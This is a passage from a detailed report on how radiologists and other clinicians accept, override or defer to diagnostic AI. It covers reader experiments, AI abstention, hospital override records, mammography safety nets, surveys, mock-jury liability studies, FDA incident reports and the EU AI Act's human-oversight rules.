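The start of the 2023 mammography experiment shows how training could go wrong. The radiologists practised on ten cases in which the AI was always right, and then followed many of its wrong suggestions. A vendor demonstration that includes only successes could also teach readers to expect the AI to be right. Training with known errors would instead mix right and wrong outputs and give the reader the correct answer after each case.

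Sites could take these cases from their own acceptance tests. After a test like the one in Tianjin, radiologists could practise on solid nodules that the AI had called calcified, mixed with ordinary cases so that they don't learn to reject everything. A site can't assume that this training works until a trial has shown that radiologists later correct more of the AI's wrong outputs without wrongly changing more of its correct ones.

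Martin's analysis suggests that radiologists may also benefit from learning how accurate they are. Among radiologists who were equally accurate without AI, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy improved more with AI. A match that was one standard deviation closer was associated with an extra 0.49 percentage points of improvement. The association is small, and it doesn't prove that feedback on confidence would produce the same gain.

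### When the AI withholds its output

Abstention removes the wrong output, so the clinician does not have to recognise it. Researchers usually estimate its benefit by simulation. They take decisions that clinicians made without AI and assume that clinicians would decide the same way if told that the AI had withheld its answer. Jabbour and colleagues tested this assumption.

The study included 259 clinicians from nine US states, most of them hospital physicians and the rest mainly physician assistants and nurse practitioners. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, meaning their lungs could not meet their body's needs. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination, or none. The clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

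Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI made a separate prediction for each condition from the chest X-ray and the patient's records. One group of 125 clinicians saw all the predictions. For the other 134, the system withheld a set of 28 predictions, about nine in ten of which were wrong, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians still saw the AI's other predictions for the same patient. The results for the conditions in that set were:

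| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back almost to the level without AI. It did not reduce missed treatments, which were about as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. A simulation would have predicted a miss rate of 31%, but the rate in the experiment was 42%. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% without AI to 55% with withheld predictions was not.

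Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Before starting, they had to confirm that the condition could be present or absent when a prediction was withheld and that they should judge for themselves, so a written explanation was not enough to prevent the rise. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions still on the screen came to mind more easily than those whose predictions were withheld. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly more difficult when the AI withheld predictions, so they did not simply overlook the message.

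Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and by 2 points among those who had. This could mean that people learn to handle abstention, but the experienced users were also more often male, older and physicians. The study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

The design favours abstention because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real system would have to rely on the image or its own uncertainty, so it would probably let more wrong predictions through and withhold more right ones, as the gates for thyroid and retinal images did. The experiment had a mild version of this problem, since about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. Every clinician also did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have affected the comparison.

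The results may not carry over directly to radiology, because the participants were mostly hospital doctors choosing treatments, and they used medical histories and blood tests as well as X-rays. The closest equivalent in imaging is a product that reports several findings but withholds one. For example, a chest X-ray product might rule out a collapsed lung but give no answer about nodules because the image is blurred, and a radiologist could take the missing answer to mean that there are no nodules.

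A safer screen might list the withheld finding as "not assessed" and require the radiologist to enter an answer before signing the report. The product could also withhold every output on an unsuitable image. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment in which withholding the AI's only output reduced the harm from its errors, but no clinical trial directly supports either design.

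Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists stop making the errors the experiment revealed, most cases should go either to a human or to AI, and rarely to a human with AI. In an editorial that RSNA (2025) announced, Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the experiment, and Eric Topol also argue for separate roles. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, one of their models for dividing the work gives some cases to AI, some to radiologists and the rest to both.

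Separate roles would stop a wrong output from influencing a radiologist, but radiologists who know that the AI left a case to them may still read it differently, as the clinicians did. Radiologists also can't override the AI on cases that only it reads, which makes the quality gate more important.

### Frequent errors in the laboratory and rare ones in practice

AI errors were far more common in these experiments than they usually are in practice. The AI was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms in the 2023 experiment and on 28 of 60 in Nottingham, including 14 missed cancers. In the Aberdeen data, Mia missed 26 cancers in 45,444 screens after recalibration, or about one in 1,750. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies published from 2019 to 2022, puts false negatives at 0.02% to 0.12%, depending on the operating threshold.

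One reason researchers add AI errors is that cancers missed by AI are rare in screening. At Aberdeen's rate, a reader would need to examine about 21,000 mammograms to encounter 12 of them. Disease is also far more common in test sets than in screening. For example, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of women with and without cancer.

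The total harm is much smaller than the high error rates suggest. If readers in Aberdeen had used Mia the way the Nottingham readers used their product, and their sensitivity on the 26 missed cancers had fallen from 71% to 39%, they would have found about 10 of the 26 instead of 18. Eight more missed cancers among 45,444 screens would be a serious harm, though correct AI marks on other cancers might offset it.

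The same error rates may also cause the experiments to understate the problem. A reader who sees an AI fail in nearly half of cases has good reason to become suspicious, while a reader in practice may go months without noticing an error and have little reason to keep checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, warns against applying the 2023 figures directly to practice. Reliance can also change over years of routine use. In the US hospital system studied in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), the share of positive AI results that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12% by the second year.

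A fault in how images are sent to the AI could make it err as often in the clinic as it does in experiments. On the sharp images from Tianjin, the AI was wrong on 31% of scans, close to the 30% in the 2023 mammography experiment. If a router began sending the sharp series, radiologists would encounter these errors after a long run of mostly correct results. The mammography readers began to follow wrong suggestions after seeing only ten correct ones, so a site can't count on its radiologists to catch the errors.

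## Hospital records of when clinicians override AI

Hospital records cover years of routine work and far more patients than any reader study, but most of them show only whether the radiologist and the AI agreed, not which was right.

### AI alerts for clots in the lungs

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied how radiologists use AI to diagnose pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Their data cover the 389 radiologists who signed the reports on 117,063 CT scans, which doctors in one US hospital system ordered for suspected clots between 2012 and August 2024. Eight sites introduced the same FDA-cleared AI between August 2019 and July 2022. The paper does not name the product or its version.

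When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the reading queue and displays a bright orange alert with a preview of the key slice and a heatmap over the suspicious area. A scan without a detected clot keeps its place and gets a grey mark. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after they had opened the case, so moving the scan up the queue could seldom help. The AI therefore worked mostly as a second opinion during the reading, and the records don't show what the radiologist thought before the alert appeared.

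On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive results and 97% of its negative ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but this gap could arise even if the AI had no influence on them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a clot. An AI with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would flag 90 patients with a clot and 18 without one. A radiologist who ignored the AI and was always right would agree with 83% of its positive results and 99% of its negative ones.

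The two kinds of override were about equally common in absolute numbers. On the 53,880 scans with both an AI result and a radiologist's diagnosis, radiologists rejected about 940 positive results and diagnosed about 850 clots that the AI had not detected.

### Learning or growing deference

In the first year after the rollout, radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2% to 3% of negative results throughout.

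Radiologists may reject fewer AI alerts over time because they have learned from their patients' outcomes that the alerts are usually right, or because they have begun to defer to the AI. Either could produce the same record. Suppose that at one hospital 12 of every 100 clot alerts are false. Its radiologists at first reject those 12 and 18 correct ones, missing 18 clots, but later reject only the false ones. At another hospital, 30 of every 100 alerts are false. Its radiologists at first reject all 30, but later reject only 12 of them and treat the other 18 patients for clots they don't have. The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% at both hospitals.

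A hospital could distinguish these cases by having other radiologists reread a sample of accepted alerts without seeing the AI's result. In the later period, 50 accepted alerts would include about ten false ones at the second hospital and none at the first.

The alerts may also have become more accurate. The vendor improved the interface during the study, and the paper doesn't report the AI's accuracy by year. If radiologists had accepted 18 more of every 100 alerts and nothing else had changed, they would have diagnosed clots on about two more of every 100 scans. But they diagnosed clots on 10.1% of scans before the AI arrived and 10.3% afterwards. The AI may therefore have raised fewer false alarms over time, although the monthly rate of diagnosis varied between 7% and 14%, which could have hidden a temporary rise. Staff turnover could also have contributed, since the average radiologist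 read these scans for less than two years of the AI period.

### Differences between radiologists

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive results and others almost none. The median rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero over five years. Among the radiologists who disagreed most (the 95th percentile), the rate fell from about 65% to 30% by year two, then rose to about 50% by year five.

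Chance may explain much of this spread. The median radiologist read about five of these scans a month and so would see about six AI alerts a year. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting an alert, about a third of those who saw six would reject none, and 6% would reject at least half. A department therefore can't judge a radiologist from one year's rejection rate unless that person has seen many alerts.

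Female radiologists rejected 11.6% of positive results and male radiologists 18.0%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the study also compared radiologists by experience and workload, and scans by time of day, so one such result could easily occur by chance. The records also can't show which group was right more often.

The system logged when radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's key image. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues divided the radiologists into four groups by how often they did this:

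| Radiologists | Alerts they hovered over | AI positives they rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 8.3% | 19.1% |
| Second quarter | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Third quarter | 26.3% | 9.1% |
| Highest quarter | 44.5% | 19.2% |

The paper suggests that the lowest group skipped the alerts and relied on their own judgement, while the highest group examined the AI's evidence and found reasons to reject it. But a radiologist who already doubts an alert has more reason to look at it, so disagreement may cause hovering rather than result from it. The log also records the duration of hovering as one minute for every radiologist, so it can't distinguish a glance from a careful look.

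### Why follow-up scans do not settle who was right

Of 35,896 patients whose first scan had an AI result, 1,375 (3.8%) had another scan within 30 days. Among those whose radiologist had rejected a positive AI result on the first scan, the AI and the radiologist both found no clot on the second scan in 65.4% of cases and both found one in 30.8%. Among those for whom only the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan, both found no clot on the second in 54.2% of cases, and only the radiologist diagnosed one again in 31.2%.

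These percentages come from few patients. The paper's figures imply that 26 patients had a second scan after a rejected AI result, and 48 had one after a clot that only the radiologist had diagnosed. In the first group, eight patients later had a clot that both the AI and the radiologist detected.

Even those eight cases don't prove the radiologist wrong, because a new clot can form after the first scan. A clear second scan doesn't prove the first diagnosis wrong either, since treatment may have worked in the meantime. Patients who return within a month probably differ from those who don't; for example, they may still have symptoms. The radiologists also had the AI's result when they read the second scan, so their agreement with it wasn't independent.

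The share of patients who died within 30 days was 4.3% before the AI was introduced and 5.1% afterwards. The paper describes mortality as roughly unchanged, although chance would not easily explain a difference this large. But emergency departments ordered 56% of the scans in the earlier period and 75% in the later one, which also included the COVID-19 pandemic. The death rates are therefore no good reason to blame the AI, but they aren't evidence that it was safe.

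### Expert review of disagreements

Northwell compared AI with radiologists on scans from 2021 to 2023. This comparison provides better evidence because experts reviewed the disagreements. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) gives the published results for 32,501 scans. The software came from Aidoc, but the article doesn't give its version. Radiologists rejected about 6% of the AI's positive results, a far smaller share than in the other hospital system.

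The experts agreed with radiologists in 85.6% of cases where they rejected a positive AI result and 89.8% of cases where they diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. Because more than half of the overrides were right, overriding reduced total errors. The percentages imply about 715 disagreements, in which the radiologists corrected roughly 630 AI errors and introduced about 80. Around 25 of those 80 errors were clots that the AI had flagged and the radiologists had dismissed.

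Northwell also reported that radiologists using the AI had a sensitivity of 99.2%, but this figure leaves out clots that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

A hospital could copy the way Northwell recorded its radiologists' diagnoses. According to AuntMinnie, radiologists had to enter yes or no in a field of the report to show whether they had found a clot. Software compared this entry with the report's text, and a person checked any mismatch. Anyone studying the records later would then have to guess less about what an ambiguous report meant.

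### A second look in German breast screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that prompts radiologists to reconsider. The study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The sites used Vara MG, which went through ten updates during the study, from version 1.0.5 to 2.6.2. Vara, its maker, is among the study's affiliations.

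The software tags more than half of the examinations as normal in the worklist. For the rest, the radiologist first reads the mammogram without any marks. If the radiologist calls an examination normal but the AI rates it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert outlines the suspicious region. The radiologist must then accept or reject the suggestion. Unlike the lung clot records, this system records the radiologist's judgement before and after the alert.

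At least one of the two readers used the AI viewer for 260,739 women. The AI rated 3,959 of their examinations (1.5%) as highly suspicious, and in 2,233 of these an alert appeared after a reader had called the examination normal. The reader accepted the alert in 1,077 cases (48%), which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Those diagnoses were 12% of all cancers found in the group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be true of most of them, but the other reader could have referred some of the women anyway.

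When the study appeared in January 2025, nobody knew how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women with cancer. The researchers planned to check after two to three years of follow-up.

Radiologists also overrode the AI in the other direction. They sent 8,032 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal to a consensus conference, where several radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman. This led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with fewer than three for the safety net.

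The normal tag may also have made radiologists search less carefully. In the group read without the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated as normal. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891, just over half the rate. But the numbers of cancers are small, the radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer, and they recalled a slightly larger share of the women in the AI group.

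That choice of viewer also let radiologists bypass the safety net without rejecting an alert. Some read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. The AI viewer was inconvenient because it lacked a synchronised zoom for part of the study, and the two programs did not display each other's annotations well at consensus conferences. The AI rated another 3,140 examinations as highly suspicious in the group where neither reader used its viewer, so no alert could appear. If alerts had been as productive there as in the AI group, they would have led to about 160 more cancer diagnoses. This is a rough estimate because the two groups differed.

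### When a panel decides whether to overrule the AI

In other screening studies, a panel reviews examinations that only the AI flagged. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a Stockholm study of 54,991 women and Lunit's Insight MMG version 1.1.6. The panel's decisions depended on who had flagged the woman:

| Flagged by | Women discussed | Recalled | Recalled women with cancer |
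|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 25% |
| Two radiologists only | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 2.5% |

The panel recalled women more often when a radiologist had flagged them than when the AI had, although it found far more cancers per recall among the AI's cases. The researchers suggest that the panel relied less on the AI than on colleagues, which could lead a service to underuse it. They acknowledge that the panel may instead have recalled fewer of the AI's cases because the signs on those mammograms were subtler. The 22% covers only the women the panel recalled. Those it dismissed probably looked less suspicious, so recalling more of them would probably have found fewer cancers per recall.

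Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, report a similar arrangement at a German screening unit between August 2023 and February 2024. Two radiologists read the mammograms of 15,356 women without seeing the AI's result. A panel then discussed every case that either radiologist or the AI, Transpara version 1.7.3, had flagged. The AI added 861 cases, of which the panel dismissed 712 and recalled 149 women, ten of whom had cancer. The radiologists found 13 cancers that the AI had not flagged, four of which were triple-negative, an aggressive type.

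The table compares these results with Aberdeen's GEMINI study and PRAIM. It includes only flags on examinations that both readers had passed, except in PRAIM, where one reader's normal result was enough to trigger the alert.

| Study | Flags per 100 women | Flagged women not recalled | Cancers found per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI | 12.4 | 95.9% | 0.8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 5.6 | 82.7% | 1.2 |
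| Stockholm | 3.4 | 95.4% | 1.0 |
| PRAIM | 0.9 | 75.8% | 9.1 |

PRAIM's safety net appeared rarely and had by far the highest yield. A service that wants radiologists to take alerts seriously could therefore start by raising the alert threshold, although the alerts would miss any cancers that score below it.

A high override rate does not prove that clinicians distrust the AI too much. For each AI flag, the Stockholm panel recalled about a quarter as many women as the panel in the study by Lehnen and colleagues, yet found almost as many cancers. The populations and products differed, and neither comparison includes cancers that appeared later in women whose flags were dismissed. A service would need to know about those later cancers to decide whether its panel overrules the AI too often.

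### What services do after a rejection

A second review can happen before or after the patient's result is final. In PRAIM, the same reader looked again immediately, which took a median of 99 seconds per examination, compared with 30 seconds when the AI had given neither a normal tag nor an alert. GEMINI used senior readers for this review, and the other two screening studies used panels. In an earlier study, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023), AI flags led to a further arbitration review, which Lehnen and colleagues say a single radiologist did. Review by a different person takes more staff time, but that person has no earlier decision to defend.

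For urgent conditions such as a lung clot, the review has to happen soon enough to change treatment. A monthly discrepancy meeting, where radiologists discuss disputed or missed findings, would be too late for the patient, but it could still reveal a type of scan that the AI or the radiologists often misread.

Feedback to the vendor is less reliable. Carey (2026), in *ECR*, reports a discussion of this at the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist at the consultancy Hardian Health, said that busy radiologists are unlikely to search documentation for an email address to report one case. He wants radiologists to be able to send vendors feedback on individual cases from within their usual software. Sergey Morozov, a consultant, described a pilot project that aims to let radiologists reject an AI result in the PACS, and stressed that somebody must check what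 they reject.

Some people at the session worried that a hospital could use recorded disagreements against a radiologist. Harvey replied that trends matter more than single cases. He argued that the AI is the problem if every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with it, but that if only one does, the problem may be that radiologist. Department-wide disagreement is a useful test for a sudden fault. Drawing conclusions about a single radiologist is riskier, because that person may have seen only a few alerts or may be the only one still checking them carefully. A department should review the disputed cases first.

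Morozov also recommended a governance committee with the power to retire a product, start new training or take a problem to the vendor. The committee would need reviews of accepted results as well as rejected ones. This workload seems manageable for a large hospital system. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded about 1,780 disagreements across eight sites over five years, or about seven a week in total. Reviewing all of them and an equal number of accepted alerts would mean about 14 scans a week.

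## Surveys, mock-jury studies and incident reports

Hospital records show how often radiologists disagree with an AI, but not why. Surveys and interviews can suggest reasons, although people don't always behave as they say they do.

### What radiologists say about a brain-bleed detector

Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists at a US practice that reads scans remotely. The radiologists used CINA version 1.0, from Avicenna.ai, which marks suspected bleeding on head CT scans. The number who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement was:

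| Statement (shortened) | Agreed (of 65) |
|---|---|
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 12 (18.5%) |
| Time spent on false alarms outweighs the benefits | 22 (33.8%) |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 7 (10.8%) |
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 33 (50.8%) |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 2 (3.1%) |
| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess my decisions | 20 (30.8%) |
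| I scrutinise a scan less if the AI calls it negative | 4 (6.2%) |
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 21 (32.3%) |

Neutral answers count as not agreeing, so some of the other 58 radiologists may have had no opinion either way on whether the AI saved them time. The paper doesn't report how many radiologists received the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

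Radiologists can reasonably distrust an alert that conflicts with their own reading, because even an accurate AI's alerts can be mostly false when few scans show a bleed. In their comments, radiologists blamed false alarms on calcium deposits, motion and streak artifacts. A quality gate could stop some scans with motion or streaks, but calcium is part of the patient's anatomy, so only a better detector would reduce the false alarms it causes.

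At least 18 of the 20 radiologists who second-guessed themselves did not say that they trusted a conflicting AI result, so an AI can unsettle people who don't trust it. The 6.2% figure for reduced scrutiny is probably too low, because people may not notice that they are searching less carefully, or may not want to say so. Many radiologists followed wrong outputs in the reader experiments, far more than a department would expect from this survey.

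Some radiologists complained that results arrived late, and one wrote of the AI, "It could potentially 'frame' me." If a correct alert arrives after the radiologist has signed the report, the record may look as if the radiologist ignored the alert. The hospital's systems should therefore log when each result became visible.

### Why some clinicians use AI as a second check

Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, conducted 43 interviews with consultants, trainee radiologists and radiographers at a Brisbane hospital before, during and after it introduced an AI for chest CT. After the rollout, some clinicians had begun to use the AI as a second safety check. Others held back because its performance was inconsistent, the hospital had communicated poorly, or they were unsure who would be legally responsible for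 a mistake.

Early complaints were mainly about organisational problems. Once people used the product, complaints about inaccurate results, poor links with other software and too much information became more prominent. Four radiologists in a small 2021 trial had described good experiences with it. A few early users can show that a product runs, but they may not encounter the problems that appear when a whole department uses it.

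The researchers counted 56 barriers and 18 helpful factors before the rollout, and 82 and 33 afterwards. The rise in barriers doesn't show that the situation got worse, because the later phase included more interviews and the number of helpful factors rose by a larger percentage. The interviews also can't show how often clinicians were right to ignore the AI. For example, the nurses in Thailand who disagreed with Google's image quality check had a clear reason, but their confidence did not prove that the images were readable.

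### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagreed with AI

The radiologists' legal worries have some experimental support. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. Each participant read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or cancer, then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

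The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the case. Two versions disclosed an error rate for the AI. The false omission rate is the share of its negative results that are wrong, and the false discovery rate is the share of its positive results that are wrong. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentage who sided with the patient:

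| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% false omission rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% false discovery rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI made the radiologist look worse than having no AI, by 16.6 percentage points in the brain bleed case. When the AI missed the same bleed as the radiologist, its agreement did not clearly help the radiologist, because the difference from the version without AI could be due to chance.

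Disclosing the error rates helped the radiologist substantially in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, the changes were 7.1 and 5.6 points. With about 136 people in each group, either change could easily be due to chance. A defence lawyer therefore can't assume that error rates will have the same effect in every case.

The error rates the researchers chose also matter. If half of an AI's alerts are wrong, a radiologist has an obvious reason to doubt any one of them. In the US hospital system where Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied lung clot alerts, radiologists rejected about 16% of them. If the radiologists were always right, the false discovery rate would be only about 16%, which might sway jurors much less.

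A 1% false omission rate can also mislead. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a bleed and the AI finds only 10 of them. If it correctly clears 931 healthy patients, 10 of its 941 negative results are wrong, or about 1%, even though it misses half the bleeds. A court would also need the AI's sensitivity to judge how much weight to give its negative result.

### Whether a logged override would help in court

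A record that the radiologist rejected the AI's result could help the patient's lawyer prove that a warning had appeared. However, some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the images in the PACS, as *Radiologist burnout* notes. Leaving the override out of the log would therefore not necessarily hide the disagreement, and might leave only the radiologist's reasons unrecorded.

People also seem less likely to side with the patient if the radiologist first read the scan without the AI. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up experiment by the same group, presented 282 people with a case in which a radiologist dismissed a correct AI alert for a brain bleed. The patient then received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the alert, 106 of 142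 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again with it.

This result favours a system that stores a first reading before it shows the AI's output. But the researchers changed both the number of readings and their order, so they can't tell which change persuaded participants. More than half still sided with the patient after two readings. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

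Neither experiment showed participants an actual log or tested whether a written reason changes the verdict. A log might help the radiologist if it recorded a careful first reading, the time the AI's result appeared and a specific reason for rejecting it, but could hurt if it showed a dismissal within two seconds. Departments should therefore ask for reasons because they help the next clinician, and treat any legal protection as uncertain.

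Mock-jury studies also leave out much of a real case, because participants read a short description alone, without hearing competing expert witnesses or talking with other jurors. Small differences in how individuals vote can become large differences in how juries vote. If 12 people voted independently at the rates in the follow-up experiment, at least 10 would side with the patient in about 38% of juries after a single reading, but in only 3% after a double reading. Discussion could make that gap larger or smaller. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, so these percentages may matter more to lawyers negotiating a settlement than to a jury.

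The experiments also include only overrides that turned out badly. At Northwell, radiologists rejected about 175 alerts for lung clots, and expert reviewers thought about 150 of those decisions were right. When a radiologist correctly dismisses a false alarm, the patient has no missed clot to sue over. In Penn State's account, Baird argues that the legal risk encourages radiologists to agree with AI, and that patients then bear the cost of unnecessary tests. A department that wants radiologists to reject false alarms needs to share that risk with them.

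### Judgements by doctors and people in another legal system

German courts decide malpractice cases without lay juries. They usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often determines the outcome. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested whether such experts might judge a doctor differently from lay jurors. In 2023 and 2024, they repeated the March 2020 US experiment reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* and added German participants.

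Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommended chemotherapy dose, which was either standard or nonstandard. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that rejecting the AI's recommendation lowered the rating only when the AI had recommended the standard dose.

But a doctor who rejected the standard recommendation also gave a nonstandard dose, so that comparison combines two decisions. Grouping the same ratings by the dose the patient received separates them:

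| Participants | Dose given | Doctor followed AI | Doctor rejected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 US adults | Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German doctors | Standard | 6.03 | 5.79 |
| | Nonstandard | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | Standard | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| | Nonstandard | 4.80 | 4.73 |

For the same dose, every group gave a higher average rating to the doctor who followed the AI. The difference could be due to chance in two cases: German doctors judging the standard dose and German adults judging the nonstandard one. The German doctors were more lenient overall, but for the nonstandard dose they also rated a doctor who overrode the AI well below one who followed it. An expert-based system may therefore not protect a radiologist from criticism for overriding AI.

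Choosing a drug dose is different from deciding whether a scan shows a bleed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to radiology. The researchers excluded 36% to 48% of each group for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks. The German doctors worked at academic hospitals and may have had less experience of giving evidence than court-appointed experts.

### Faults reported to the FDA

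Incident reports describe events that happened to real patients. In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report certain device faults and injuries to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Researchers classified 266 reports on 25 machine-learning devices, filed between January 2015 and October 2021, and found that 218 (82%) arose from problems with the data entering the device.

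That figure is weak evidence of how often poor images cause AI errors, because in 203 of the 218 reports the device had captured no data, mostly due to mechanical faults such as a broken part or a scan that stopped halfway. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 15 reports described faulty data, such as artifacts, cut-off images or known lesions that were barely visible. Another 25 described wrong results from the algorithm.

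Problems with how people used the devices caused 18 of the reports, and 10 of these (56%) involved harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports (13%) caused by device problems. This doesn't prove that mistakes in use are more dangerous, because a harmless mistake by a user may never reach the database, whereas manufacturers must report a malfunction that could cause serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt.

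More than half of the 43 reports of harm involved extra exposure to X-rays, often because a faulty scan had to be repeated. One death followed a heart ultrasound in which the user had replaced the manufacturer's settings with their own. The images did not show a severely leaking valve, which delayed treatment, though it is unclear from the report whether the delay affected the outcome. A change to the acquisition protocol can hide disease from everyone who looks at the images, with or without AI.

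### A false negative in a heart scan

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which it is harder to tell what failed. On 18 January 2019, a hospital patient had a negative result from HeartFlow's analysis, which uses CT images to estimate whether narrowed heart arteries restrict blood flow. The patient later developed serious chest pain. After another CT scan, doctors learned that the earlier result had been a false negative and urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor passes a thin tube into the heart's arteries.

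HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to an analyst's mistake, not its software. Babic and colleagues argue that "injury" was therefore the wrong classification for this report. However, they also note that user error can contribute to a reportable event. The doctor who received the result had no obvious way to separate the analyst's work from the software's. If a vendor's process includes human analysts, a hospital should test the result of the whole process. It should also ask for a second analysis when a negative result conflicts with the patient's symptoms.

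### Why the reports can't show how safe a product is

Babic and colleagues examined 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 594 concerned two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, so the overall figures are of little use for assessing imaging AI. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 73% did not record whether the person reporting it was a health professional. Two reports listed a death, but nothing in the text of either indicated that the device was responsible.

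Even someone who reads the full reports often can't tell whether AI was involved. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and found that 108 (25.2%) were potentially related to AI. Another 148 (34.5%) did not contain enough information to decide.

The database also doesn't record how often people used each product. A product with 20 reports may be safer than one with two if it has analysed a hundred times as many scans. A manufacturer that reports every fault can also look worse than one that reports only some of them.

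Some of the most important AI faults may never be reported. Babic and colleagues point out that doctors may simply ignore a product that doesn't help them. Incident reports describe one event at a time, but many AI faults show up only across a group of patients. After the software update in Aberdeen, Mia's recall rate more than doubled, but any one of the extra recalls would have looked like an ordinary false alarm. For another hospital to recognise the same problem, a site would have to report the pattern itself, with the product version, the scanner's settings and the number of scans affected.

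## What laws, standards and professional guidance require

Incident-reporting rules usually apply after something has gone wrong, but other rules apply earlier, while a maker designs a product or a hospital prepares to use it. Some of these are laws, and the rest are guidance or technical standards, which matter mainly because regulators, buyers and courts may refer to them.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

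The EU AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" AI systems. In medicine, these are mainly AI products that need an independent check under EU device law before sale, including most software that helps diagnose disease from images. Article 14 covers human oversight and mainly sets duties for the provider, usually the maker. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, dated 27 July 2026, marks no changes to the article from that year's amendments.

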